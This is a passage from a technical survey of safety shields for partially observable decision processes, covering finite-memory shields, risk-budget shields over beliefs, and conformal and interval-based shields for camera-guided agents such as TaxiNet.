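The agent observes the memory node as well as the usual observation, so a memoryless policy for the product is the same as a controller with k memory nodes for the original POMDP.

The 2017 paper also defines a permissive finite-state controller as a set of controllers that all meet the specification. To find one, Junges and colleagues propose collecting several controllers that work, choosing a range of probabilities that includes them and excludes known failures, and proving that no controller in this range fails. Whether a controller meets an avoid specification depends only on which actions have positive probability, so a permissive controller can be a list of allowed actions for each memory node and observation, which is a shield with finite memory.

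Such a shield has to treat many histories alike. It stays sound if each memory node n has a set K(n) that contains every state the agent could be in when the memory is at n. This leads to three conditions:

- K contains the whole initial support at the initial node.
- If node n allows action a and observation o follows, then Post(K(n), a) ∩ γ(o) is a subset of K(m), where m is the next node.
- No K(n) contains a bad state, and every node allows at least one action.

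By induction, the true support then always lies inside K(n), so the agent stays safe and never gets stuck. When a designer merges two nodes, the merged node's set must contain all states from both. Leaving out unlikely states would break the induction, while including extra ones only makes the shield more restrictive.

A simple kind of memory is a window of the most recent observations and actions. If the shield for the robot in the dark keeps only the latest observation, the set for "dark" has to be {L, R}. After the robot looks, finds itself at L and then stays, the exact support is {L}, but this shield still blocks the harmless move to the right until the robot looks again.

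In some games, no window is long enough. In the three-state game of De Wulf and colleagues, action a is safe in states 1 and 3, and action b is safe in state 2. The environment can alternate between states 1 and 3 and show y each time, until the window contains only a and y, and either state is then possible. If the agent plays a and observes x, it could be in state 1 or state 2, and no action is safe in both. A single bit that flips in every round solves the problem, because the game is in state 1 in every second round.

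Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, make a similar comparison for rewards. A window keeps the most recent information, whereas a memory that the agent updates selectively can keep an important clue for a long time. They also calculate how much reward an agent must lose when its memory has only B bits. In one example, an object moves around a circle of K positions. After an initial position reading, a sensor reports the object's position with probability q and otherwise only its latest move. The agent earns 1 for each correct guess of the position. If the sensor never fails and 2ᴮ divides K, even the best controller loses

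γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) · (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

With 16 positions, two bits of memory, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the loss is 5.4 out of a possible 10. With four bits, the memory has one state for each position and the loss disappears. If a wrong guess were fatal, a safe agent would need all four bits.

### Learning small controllers

*Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning*, by Zhang, Wu and Lin (2017), constructs a supervisor that is close to a shield with finite memory. The supervisor is a finite automaton that reads observation-action pairs and can allow several actions after the same history. The method determines the number of memory states automatically and never leaves the agent stuck, but it covers only requirements with a fixed number of steps.

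In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove that if some policy stays safe forever with probability greater than α, then some finite-memory policy does too. Their proof relies on the fact that a run that stays safe forever almost surely reaches a belief from which zero risk is possible. The agent can follow the original policy for a large enough number of steps and switch to a zero-risk policy when it reaches such a belief.

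The theorem does not specify how much memory is needed, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the minimum is undecidable in general for numerical requirements. Fixing the amount of memory makes the search decidable, and *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) reports that it is NP-complete for deterministic controllers. A search with fixed memory is incomplete, because a suitable controller with more memory may exist even if the search finds none.

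Chakraborty and colleagues therefore let their program, CPLUS, determine the size. A sampling-based planner recommends actions for selected histories, and a learning algorithm builds a small automaton that reproduces them. The model checker Storm then calculates the automaton's exact probability of staying safe. If this is too low, Storm returns a set of harmful runs, and CPLUS searches them for a point where the automaton's action differed from the planner's. It corrects the automaton there and repeats the process. If it finds no such point, it stops without a solution.

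In a hallway where the robot must go right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds. A competing tool, PAYNT, searches through controllers of increasing size and found none within ten minutes. PAYNT did better on random grids where a single-node controller was enough, taking about 0.01 seconds or less. CPLUS failed on all five 20 × 20 grids when the required probability of staying safe was above 0.5.

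Methods that first learn the policy with a neural network can handle much larger models. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains a network with memory, extracts a small controller that imitates it, and calculates the controller's exact performance. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, a controller with three nodes reached its goal with probability 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the established solver SAYNT. On a rock-collecting problem with 11,000 states, SAYNT did better.

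Unlike a shield, each of these recent programs returns a single controller instead of a set of allowed actions, so a learning agent has nothing left to explore. The programs also do not guarantee zero risk, because the verified probability of success may be less than one. In an Intercept model with 130,000 states, the best controllers extracted by Hudák and colleagues succeeded with probability 0.99.

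## Accepting a bounded risk: shields over approximate beliefs

If a robot's sensor reports the wrong position once in a hundred times, the robot never becomes certain where it is, however often it looks. A shield that rules out all harm therefore never lets it move. A designer who wants the robot to move has to accept some risk. The shield then has to track the belief rather than rely only on the POMDP's graph, so wrong probabilities in the model now lead to wrong decisions.

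### Two gambles, one limit

Merging two risk-free policies gives another risk-free policy, which is why an exact shield for an avoid specification has a single most permissive form. Once some risk is acceptable, merging two policies that each respect the limit can produce one that exceeds it, so a single most permissive shield may not exist, even if the agent sees the state. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example. The agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the probability of harm over the whole run may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the first room respects the limit, as does one that takes it only in the second, but a policy that takes it in both makes harm certain.

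If the agent picks the fatal action in the first room, whether the shield should intervene depends on what the agent would have done in the second room, which cannot be observed in this run. Blocking the action interferes with one acceptable policy, but allowing it means the shield must block the fatal action in the second room, which interferes with the other. Heck and colleagues construct such an example for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

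The designer therefore has to choose among shields. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, a saturated shield can let the agent take the fatal action with probability up to p in the first room and up to 1 − p in the second, so the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Each p between 0 and 1 gives a different shield, and none allows every policy that another allows.

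### A threshold on the belief

The simplest shield for hidden states reuses the visible-state table, which lists the allowed actions for each state. It adds up the belief in all states where the table allows action a, and allows a if the sum is at least a threshold β:

Σ b(s) ≥ β, summed over the states s in which the table allows a

Scarbro and Mangal build their shields on this test. Here is the result for the robot after one look that showed L, when its belief in L is 0.99:

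| Action | Belief that the action is safe | β = 0.95 | β = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.01 | blocked | blocked |
| right | 0.99 | allowed | blocked |
| stay | 1 | allowed | allowed |
| look | 1 | allowed | allowed |

With the stricter threshold, the robot has to look again. If the second look also shows L, which happens about 98% of the time, the belief in L rises to 0.9999 and the robot may go. If it shows R, the belief returns to 0.5. The rule requires only one sum per action, and it lets the robot reach its goal where an exact shield would hold it back forever.

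### Why the hatch gets through

The rule has the same flaw as the table. In the room above the two dark positions, the robot knows where it is, and the table allows the hatch because L and R each have a safe move. The sum for the hatch is therefore 1, and the shield allows it at every threshold. If the robot can neither look nor stay after the drop, each of its two moves is safe with probability 0.5. A β above 0.5 blocks both moves and leaves the robot stuck, while a lower β allows both and half of all robots fall. Raising β to 1 reproduces the cautious patch rather than the exact shield, since an action is then allowed only if every possible state's row allows it.

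The error lies in the order of two operations. Let h(s, π) be the probability of harm from state s under policy π. The table evaluates each state with the policy that is best for that state, so lifting it to a belief amounts to using the first of these two quantities, while the agent faces the second:

Σₛ b(s) · min_π h(s, π) ≤ min_π Σₛ b(s) · h(s, π)

On the right side, a single policy that depends only on observations has to work for all the states at once. For the robot below the hatch, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.5. Using the left side amounts to assuming that the agent will see the state from the next step on. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) state that the guarantee they aim for with a related shield assumes perfect perception after the current action, which they describe as a best case.

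The flaw does little damage to an agent that always has a harmless action, such as a car that can brake, but it can be serious for other agents. Scarbro and Mangal tested the threshold rule on a version of the Obstacle grid with 50 states and only three observations. At the threshold with the fewest accidents, 16% of runs still ended in an accident and 52% ended with the agent stuck. Some of these accidents may stem from errors in the estimated observation probabilities, which the belief calculation assumed were correct.

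### How small risks add up

A threshold for each step says little about a long run. If every step carries a risk of at most r, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the agent survives n steps with probability at least (1 − r)ⁿ. The probability of harm is therefore at most

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.01, this is about 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.63 after 100 and 0.99 after 500.

Scarbro and colleagues prove this bound for visible states. Their shield allows an action if the probability of harm within a fixed number of steps is at most r, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible after that action. This probability includes immediate harm, so an allowed action causes immediate harm with probability at most r. If the next state also has an allowed action, the same argument applies there.

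The bound does not depend on how far the shield looks ahead. Suppose that at each step a robot can either wait safely or take an icy shortcut, where it falls with probability 0.01 and otherwise ends up where it started. The shield calculates the shortcut's risk as if the robot will wait from the next step on, so the result is 0.01 for any lookahead. A robot that takes the shortcut 100 times falls with probability 0.63, which is exactly the bound.

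The proof works only if the agent never gets stuck with no action the shield allows, and the threshold does not ensure this. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and an action leads with probability 0.99 to a ledge, where even the best action has a risk of 0.0101, and otherwise to a harmless place. The action's risk is 0.99 · 0.0101 = 0.009999, so the shield allows it, but on the ledge the shield blocks every action. Scarbro and colleagues show that the probability of getting stuck in this way can be arbitrarily close to one.

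When no action is safe enough, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) falls back to allowing actions nearly as safe as the safest one. The agent can always continue, but the shield no longer guarantees the risk bound, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. The δ-shields that Heck and colleagues discuss have a similar weakness. They block an action only if its risk is more than a certain multiple of the safest action's, so a series of modest increases can push the risk of the whole run past any limit.

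For hidden states, Scarbro and Mangal prove a two-factor version of the bound. If γ is the lowest probability with which an action from the table keeps the agent in a certain set of safe states, the agent stays in that set for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. In the Obstacle grid, γ is 1, so β = 0.95 guarantees a probability of only 0.28 for 25 steps. With a stricter form of the rule, which also allows for uncertain error rates, 94% of test runs avoided accidents, but most of these did so because the agent got stuck, which happened in 81% of runs. With β = 0.85, the guarantee falls to 0.02, while about 88% of runs avoided accidents.

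The bound is loose partly because the agent rarely takes the full permitted risk at every step, and partly because some hidden hazards never change. If a bridge is rotten with probability 0.01 and a rotten bridge collapses at the first crossing, a robot that crosses it 100 times has a total risk of 0.01. After one successful crossing, its belief that the bridge is rotten drops to zero. Risk does accumulate when the hazard is independent each time, as with slipping on ice.

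### A budget for the whole run

To keep the total risk below 0.05 over 100 steps, a designer who limits each step separately needs a threshold of about 0.0005. Such a shield would block the robot's move to the right even if its belief in L were 0.999. If the shield instead limits the total risk over the whole run, the agent can use the same 0.05 on a single risky action that is worth taking.

Heck and colleagues compare two shields of this kind on an example that can be pictured as three icy roads in a row, each with a crash probability of 0.1. Only the first two have a safe detour. A driver who takes both detours crashes with probability 0.1, a driver who takes only one with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and a driver who takes neither with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The limit on the crash probability for the whole run is 0.2, so the driver may skip one detour but not both.

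| Choice | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Icy road at the start | allows it (0.19) | blocks it (0.271) |
| Second icy road after a detour | allows it (0.19) | allows it (0.19) |
| Second icy road after the first | blocks it (0.271) | cannot occur |

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent makes the safest choices wherever its behavior has not yet been observed, while the pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous ones. Both add up the consequences of the choices made so far, weighted by the probability of reaching each choice, and compare the total with the limit. They also work for agents that choose at random. For a driver who flips a coin at the first road, the total is 0.145 under the optimistic shield and 0.2305 under the pessimistic one, so again only the optimistic shield allows the coin flip.

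The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it may let other policies exceed it. In the example with two rooms, it allows the fatal action in both, so an agent can be certain to come to harm even though the limit is 0.5. The pessimistic shield always keeps the limit but blocks the fatal action in both rooms, although allowing it in one of them would be acceptable. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, pessimistic shields allowed no more than classical shields, and optimistic ones blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

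Another proposed shield learns from earlier runs. It starts by allowing only the safest actions and records the actions the agent selects. After each run, it also allows the recorded actions that keep the worst-case risk within the limit. It must wait until the run ends to add them. In the two-room example, a shield that updated immediately would allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, because it would have no record of the other room.

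Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining budget part of the state. When the agent acts, it must also say how much budget q(s′) it will have in each possible next state, and the shield enforces two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget.
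- No new budget is smaller than an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state.

This resolves the two-room dilemma because the agent has to divide its budget of 0.5 before it knows which room it will reach. It can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, and may then take the fatal action only in the first. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget stays within the limit, both during and after training. A tighter upper bound on the true lowest risk brings the best reward under the shield closer to the best reward of any policy within the limit.

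### From states to beliefs

All of these budgets assume that the agent sees its state. To use them in a POMDP, a designer can treat each belief as a state. The next belief depends on the observation o, so the first condition becomes

Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) · q(o) ≤ q

For example, the robot starts at even odds with a risk budget of 0.005 and takes one look. Moving after a single look carries a risk of 0.01, which is too much if the robot allots 0.005 to each result. But it can allot 0.01 to "L" and nothing to "R". It then moves right if it sees L and otherwise stays put permanently, since staying carries no risk.

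This is harder to scale up because there are infinitely many beliefs, and no algorithm can decide in every POMDP whether the lowest achievable risk is below a given threshold. The second condition requires only an upper bound on that risk, which an algorithm can provide. The pessimistic shield requires the highest risk that any agent could cause. This is the maximum probability of reaching a set of states, which no algorithm can approximate in general. An upper bound is enough here too, and the designer can get one by computing the highest risk from an agent that observes the full state, though this makes the shield even more cautious.

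If no model is available, the agent can try to learn the risk instead. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the calculated risk with a neural network's prediction of future costs. The budget then limits the expected discounted cost, but the agent can exceed this limit by an amount that depends on the network's error. The method still uses states rather than beliefs.

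### Errors that keep a shield safe

Exact risks over beliefs are infeasible to compute, so whether a shield can be trusted depends on the direction of its error. A shield that overestimates the lowest achievable risk blocks too much, while one that underestimates it may let the agent into a trap. Value iteration, the usual method when states are visible, starts by assigning zero risk to every state that is not already bad, then adds the harm that can occur within one step, two steps and so on. If it stops early, it misses later harm and so underestimates the risk, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out. They therefore use variants that also compute an upper bound.

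A grid over the beliefs has the same defect. The designer calculates the risk at selected beliefs and interpolates linearly between them. Under a fixed policy, the risk is a linear function of the belief. The lowest risk over all policies is therefore concave, so interpolation can underestimate it but never overestimate it. For the robot that can only move left or right, the lowest risk is min(p, 1 − p), where p is its belief in L. If the grid contains only p = 0 and p = 1, where the risk is zero, interpolation also gives zero at p = 0.5, where the true value is 0.5. This is the mistake that let the robot through the hatch. The interpolated value is the risk for an agent that is also told which grid point applies.

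A designer can easily use a list of policies to get an upper bound on the minimum risk. The designer computes the risk h(s, π) of each listed policy π from each state s, then uses the smallest of the sums Σₛ b(s) · h(s, π) as the bound. The true minimum is taken over all policies, not just those listed, so it can't be higher than this bound. Using a short list therefore makes the shield more cautious without making it unsafe.

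Another approach explores the tree of possible beliefs to a limited depth. At the edge of the explored part, assuming no further harm gives a lower bound on the risk, and assuming certain harm gives an upper bound. For the hatch, the bounds after one step are 0 and 1. After two steps, both are 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05 and one step of lookahead, a shield that uses the lower bound lets the robot drop, while one that uses the upper bound blocks it.

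Assuming certain harm at the edge of the tree can be too strict, though. A robot that waits safely in the room above would always have an upper bound of 1, since its run never ends. Instead, the shield can assign zero risk to every belief whose support is in the exact winning region, or use the risk of a known fallback policy. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) plans with a tree of this kind in continuous spaces. It ensures safety with respect to the tree expanded so far, but this guarantee doesn't cover harm beyond the edge.

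### What particles leave out

In large POMDPs, planners often have to represent the belief by particles, which are sampled states. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses a version in which each particle moves at random according to the model. A particle's weight is the product of the probabilities of the observations given its successive states. The estimated risk of an action is the share of the total weight on particles for which the action would be harmful. A state that no particle has visited contributes nothing to this estimate, even if the observations strongly suggest it.

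Unlike the bounds above, this estimate can err in either direction. If an action has a true risk of 0.06 and the threshold is 0.05, a shield with 100 independent, equally weighted particles allows the action 44% of the time, because the action leads to harm in five or fewer of them.

A margin helps if the particles are independent draws from the true belief. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, adding 0.019 to an estimate from 10,000 such particles gives a value that is too low at most once in a thousand times. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one underestimate can still be as high as 0.1. In practice, the draws are not independent, because a particle filter usually copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones, so an error at one step carries over to the next.

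*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a lower bound of (1 − δ)ᴹ on the probability of staying safe through M measurements, where δ is the risk permitted between one measurement and the next. The proof depends on the assumption that a belief within the permitted risk before a measurement is still within it afterwards. The paper acknowledges that resampling could break this assumption by multiplying the unsafe particles, though it reports no such case in its simulations and experiments. Even without resampling, a Bayesian update can break it. If an unsafe state has probability 0.04 and the sensor returns a reading that is ten times as likely there as elsewhere, the probability rises to 0.29.

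A shield that works with a set of beliefs instead of a single one must err toward including too many. Scarbro and Mangal calculate a region that contains every belief consistent with the history and their uncertain error rates. They allow an action only if it passes the threshold test at the worst belief in the region, so extra beliefs can only make the shield block more actions. Their faster variant tests up to 500 sampled beliefs, so it may miss the worst one, and they don't claim the same guarantee for it.

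### Rules and planners with a risk limit

Some methods give up the guarantee and aim for good behaviour in practice. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) adds expert rules to POMCP, the planner that simulates from sampled states. The expert supplies a rule template, such as "drive fast only if confident that the aisle is clear", and the method infers the threshold for "confident" from earlier runs of the planner. In an example from *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, the robot usually drove fast when the probability of clutter was below 7%. Before the simulations begin, the shield blocks actions that break the rule.

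The rules improved performance by a statistically significant margin on a standard problem and on one inspired by robotics. But the 7% comes from the planner's behavior rather than a calculation of risk, so it doesn't limit the probability of an accident. The shield also checks only the first action of each simulation.

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, let the designer set the limit directly. Their planner searches a tree of beliefs, and a neural network estimates the return and the probability of later failure at the edge of the tree. If an action fails immediately with probability p and later with probability p′, its estimated risk is

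p + δ(1 − p)p′

where δ is a discount for later failures. The search averages these estimates for each action and chooses among the actions below a threshold. Because a fixed threshold may exclude every action, the planner adapts it. The threshold rises after the search tries an action whose estimated risk exceeds it and falls a little after other actions. It never falls below the designer's limit, and it rises as far as necessary for at least one action to qualify.

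The planner therefore never gets stuck, but it can take an action whose risk is above the limit. The estimated risk can also be too low, because a δ below 1 makes later failures count for less than their probability, and because the network receives only the mean and spread of the belief, which may hide a small chance of being somewhere dangerous.

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In LightDark, an agent on a line must stop at the origin but can observe its position accurately only near a distant light. In the second problem, an aircraft must avoid another aircraft, and in the third, an operator must store carbon dioxide underground without letting it leak. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed.

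| Method | LightDark (limit 1%) | Aircraft (limit 1%) | Carbon storage (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Trained with a fixed threshold | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Search without the network | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| Policy network alone | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Failure estimate alone | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The full planner matched its limits, while the version with a fixed threshold failed far more often on two of the problems. The agent in the last row, which looked one step ahead and used only the learned risk estimate, failed in 80% of LightDark runs, which is a reason not to rely on such an estimate alone. One hundred runs are too few to confirm a limit of 1%, since a planner with a true failure rate of 3% would complete them without a failure about 5% of the time. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold with approximate estimates may cause deviations from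 the target.

Planners with the same numerical limit may have different safety guarantees. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires a robot to keep its distance from moving agents with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over the steps of a run. With δ = 0.05, a robot that comes too close in 5 of every 100 steps meets this requirement, even though every run contains a violation.

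## 2025 to 2026: shields for agents that see through a neural network

To update its belief, a shield needs the probability of each observation in each state. Nobody can list these probabilities for a camera, because there are too many possible images, and each one depends on light, weather and dirt on the lens. Designers therefore use a neural network to reduce each image to an estimate of the state, which the shield treats as its observation. They still have to find out how often the network errs in each state, using a limited number of images whose true state is known.

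### Guiding an aircraft by camera

The usual test case is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle at which it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. To analyse the system, researchers divide the distance into five ranges and the angle into three. This gives 15 states, plus a failure state for when the aircraft has strayed too far.

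Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, built a perception model of TaxiNet by counting. For each true state, they divided the number of images that produced a given output by the total number of images. They did this separately for bright and dark images. Here are the counts of four outputs for an aircraft that is slightly to one side of the line and pointing straight ahead:

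| TaxiNet's output | Bright images | Dark images |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly to that side, pointing straight (correct) | 475 | 125 |
| On the line, pointing straight | 45 | 203 |
| On the line, turned one way | 39 | 765 |
| On the line, turned the other way | 3 | 1 |

Over all states, the heading estimate was right for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. In the dark, TaxiNet usually misclassified the sideways offset as a turn, almost always in the same direction, so a controller that uses this output corrects a turn the aircraft never made. Textbook models of sensor noise, such as a bell curve centred on the true position, don't fit these errors.

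### A set of states instead of a single estimate

In 2025, Scarbro and colleagues proposed a shield that doesn't need a perception model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the network's single estimate of the state with a set of states. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − a, where the designer chooses a.

The method requires calibration images, which are labelled images not used to train the network. In the standard version, each calibration image receives a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true state, so a high score means a bad estimate. With n images, the designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the score q at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. The prediction set for a new image contains every state to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − q. For example, with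 99 images and a = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. If q is 0.9, the set contains every state with a probability of at least 0.1.

This works if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 0.95. The argument requires no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

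The shield allows only the actions that the visible-state table lists for every state in the prediction set. This applies the cautious patch for the robot in the dark to a set that changes with each image, and like that patch, it would let the robot drop through the hatch. The shield also uses only the latest image, so the set can include states that earlier images ruled out.

The probability 1 − a is an average over all images. If a is 0.05 and one state accounts for 4% of the images, the prediction set could miss that state every time it occurs and still satisfy the guarantee.

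### How the agent's own actions break the guarantee

Suppose the prediction set contains the true state for 99% of images taken near the centreline but only 60% of those taken near the edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, the overall coverage rate is 0.9 · 0.99 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.951. If the aircraft then spends half its time near the edge, the rate falls to 0.5 · 0.99 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.795. The network and the lighting are the same, but the controller visits different states, so the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images.

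Adding a shield also changes where the agent goes. Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − a, an action the shield allows has an acceptable risk, with that risk calculated as though the agent will see perfectly from the next step on. They don't prove this, because their calibration data come from an agent that acts at random without a shield. They do prove the bound on accumulated risk for agents that see their state. For hidden states, they suggest running the shielded agent in simulation, calibrating again with the new images, rebuilding the shield and repeating the process, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

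*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the same circularity for a robot near a pedestrian. If the robot changes its policy, the pedestrian walks differently, so the robot needs a different safety margin, which changes its policy again. The paper proposes updating the policy in steps and using a form of conformal prediction that tolerates some change in the data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly carries a safety guarantee from one policy to the next by bounding how much the update can change the data.

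Another remedy is to weight the calibration images differently. In the taxiway example, each edge image would count nine times as much as each centre image, so that both groups have the same total weight. To choose the weights, the designer has to know how often the new policy visits each kind of state. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which starts from a policy already known to be safe, notes that such weights are difficult to compute in practice, especially for high-dimensional data.

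### A robot on a simulated taxiway

Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield on a Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot that took the place of the aircraft on a simulated taxiway. They placed it at random positions and collected 5,500 camera images. They used 60% to train a network and 15%, or 825 images, for calibration. The network estimates distance and heading separately, and the shield considers every combination of the two prediction sets. If each set contains its true value with probability 0.95, both do with probability at least 0.90.

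At each step, the robot can go straight, left or right, with a small chance of moving in a direction it did not choose. The visible-state table allows an action if the risk of failure within five steps is at most 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the setting. Scarbro and colleagues counted how often each prediction set occurred in each state and calculated the outcomes for runs of up to 30 steps, without driving the robot. They considered agents that chose the safest allowed action, a random one or the worst one.

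They compared the conformal shield with a simple shield that uses only the network's best estimate. The simple shield always allowed at least one action, so its agent never got stuck. With prediction sets at the 0.95 level, the conformal shield reduced failures, rarely left the agent stuck, and succeeded more often than the simple shield. At 0.99 and 0.995, the sets were larger and failures fell further, but the agent got stuck so often that fewer runs succeeded than with the simple shield. In a later test by Scarbro and Mangal with the same network, 85.5% of runs at the 0.995 level ended with the agent stuck.

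### From test images to intervals

Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield that tracks history and uses a perception model with interval probabilities, but they assume the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers the opposite case, in which the agent sees its state but the designer has to estimate intervals for the transition probabilities.

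Suppose a designer tests the robot in the dark, having it look 100 times at each position, and it reports the wrong position once at L and once at R. The estimated error rate is 1%, but 100 tests are too few to establish that precisely. Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which here range from 0.03% to 5.4%. If the true rate were 5.4%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one error in 100 tests, and if it were 0.03%, there would be the same chance of seeing at least one. Other common intervals are narrower, but in small samples they can miss the true rate more often than stated.

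The width of the interval can determine whether the robot may move. If the robot starts at even odds and sees "L", its belief in L is 0.99 at an error rate of 1%, but about 0.946 at 5.4%. With a threshold of 0.95, a shield that uses only the 1% estimate lets the robot go right, while a shield that allows for the whole interval makes it look again. With 1,000 tests and ten errors at each position, the interval shrinks to between 0.5% and 1.8%. The belief in L is then at least 0.98, so both shields let the robot go.

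The shield needs every interval to contain its true rate. With 16 states and 16 outputs, TaxiNet has 256 intervals. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses its true rate is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. To be 95% confident in all 256, the designer can allow each interval a 0.05/256 chance of missing, or about 0.0002. This widens the intervals. For one error in 100 tests, the upper limit rises from 5.4% to about 11%. Scarbro and Mangal report using a significance level of 0.05 in their experiments. If they applied it to each interval separately, the union bound would give no guarantee for TaxiNet, because 256 · 0.05 is greater than 1.

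Each interval describes the network's errors in a single state, so unlike the conformal guarantee, it doesn't depend on how often the agent visits each state. This protects the shield against changes in the controller, provided that the errors are similar throughout the state. If a state covers a strip of taxiway one metre wide and the network errs mostly along one side, it will make more errors under a controller that keeps to that side. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), which had already combined Clopper–Pearson intervals with the union bound to verify perception systems, enlarges its intervals to allow for such differences.

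### Tracking every belief the data allow

Because the error rates are uncertain, the same history can lead to many beliefs, one for each perception model that fits the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal also let the rates change from step to step within the intervals, so the shield can update its set of beliefs after each observation without reprocessing the whole history. Letting the rates change makes the shield stricter, because the set then includes beliefs that no constant error rates could produce.

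The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. Each update can combine every extreme belief with every extreme choice of error rates, so the number of corners grows exponentially. The shield instead stores a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. These limits form an envelope that contains every possible belief and some impossible ones.

The shield updates the envelope using linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Bayes' rule doesn't fit this form directly. Its first step, which applies the transition probabilities to get the probability y of a state, is linear. The next step multiplies y by w, the unknown probability of the observation in that state, and the product u = yw is not linear.

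If y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear condition on u:

u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻

Three similar conditions follow from the other limits on y and w. Together, they allow every true product and some false ones, so they can enlarge the envelope but never exclude a possible belief. The last step of Bayes' rule divides by the sum of all the products. The Charnes–Cooper transformation, a change of variables, makes this step linear without further loss of accuracy.

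The shield solves one linear program for each limit, so TaxiNet's 16 states require 32 programs per update. Scarbro and Mangal measured an average of 83 milliseconds per use, compared with 9.4 microseconds for a shield that tracks a single belief.

The shield finds the worst belief in the envelope with one more linear program, then applies the threshold rule to that belief to decide whether to allow the action.

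Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states and an agent that stays where it is. Before the observation, the belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The perception system can return o or ō, and the data give these intervals:

| True state | Probability of o | Probability of ō | Probability of o, using both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
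| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The last column is narrower because the two probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose the system returns o. The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief was 0.4, o was as unlikely as possible in state 1, and o was as likely as possible in state 2:

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

The opposite choices give the highest value:

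0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871

If an action is safe only in state 1, the lowest possible belief that it is safe is 7/13 (about 0.538), so the shield blocks it at a threshold of 0.6 and allows it at 0.5. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would calculate a belief of 0.727 and allow the action at both thresholds.

### A guarantee with two probabilities

The guarantee uses the bound (βγ)ᴴ, where β is the threshold and γ is the lowest probability with which an action from the visible-state table keeps the agent in a set C of safe states. If λ is the confidence that all the intervals are correct, then

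Pr( Pr(the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ) ≥ λ

The inner probability covers the random movements and perception errors in a run, while the outer one covers variation in the test data. If many designers each collected their own data and built a shield with λ = 0.95, we would expect at least 95% of the shields to meet the inner bound. A designer can't tell from the data alone whether a particular shield meets it.

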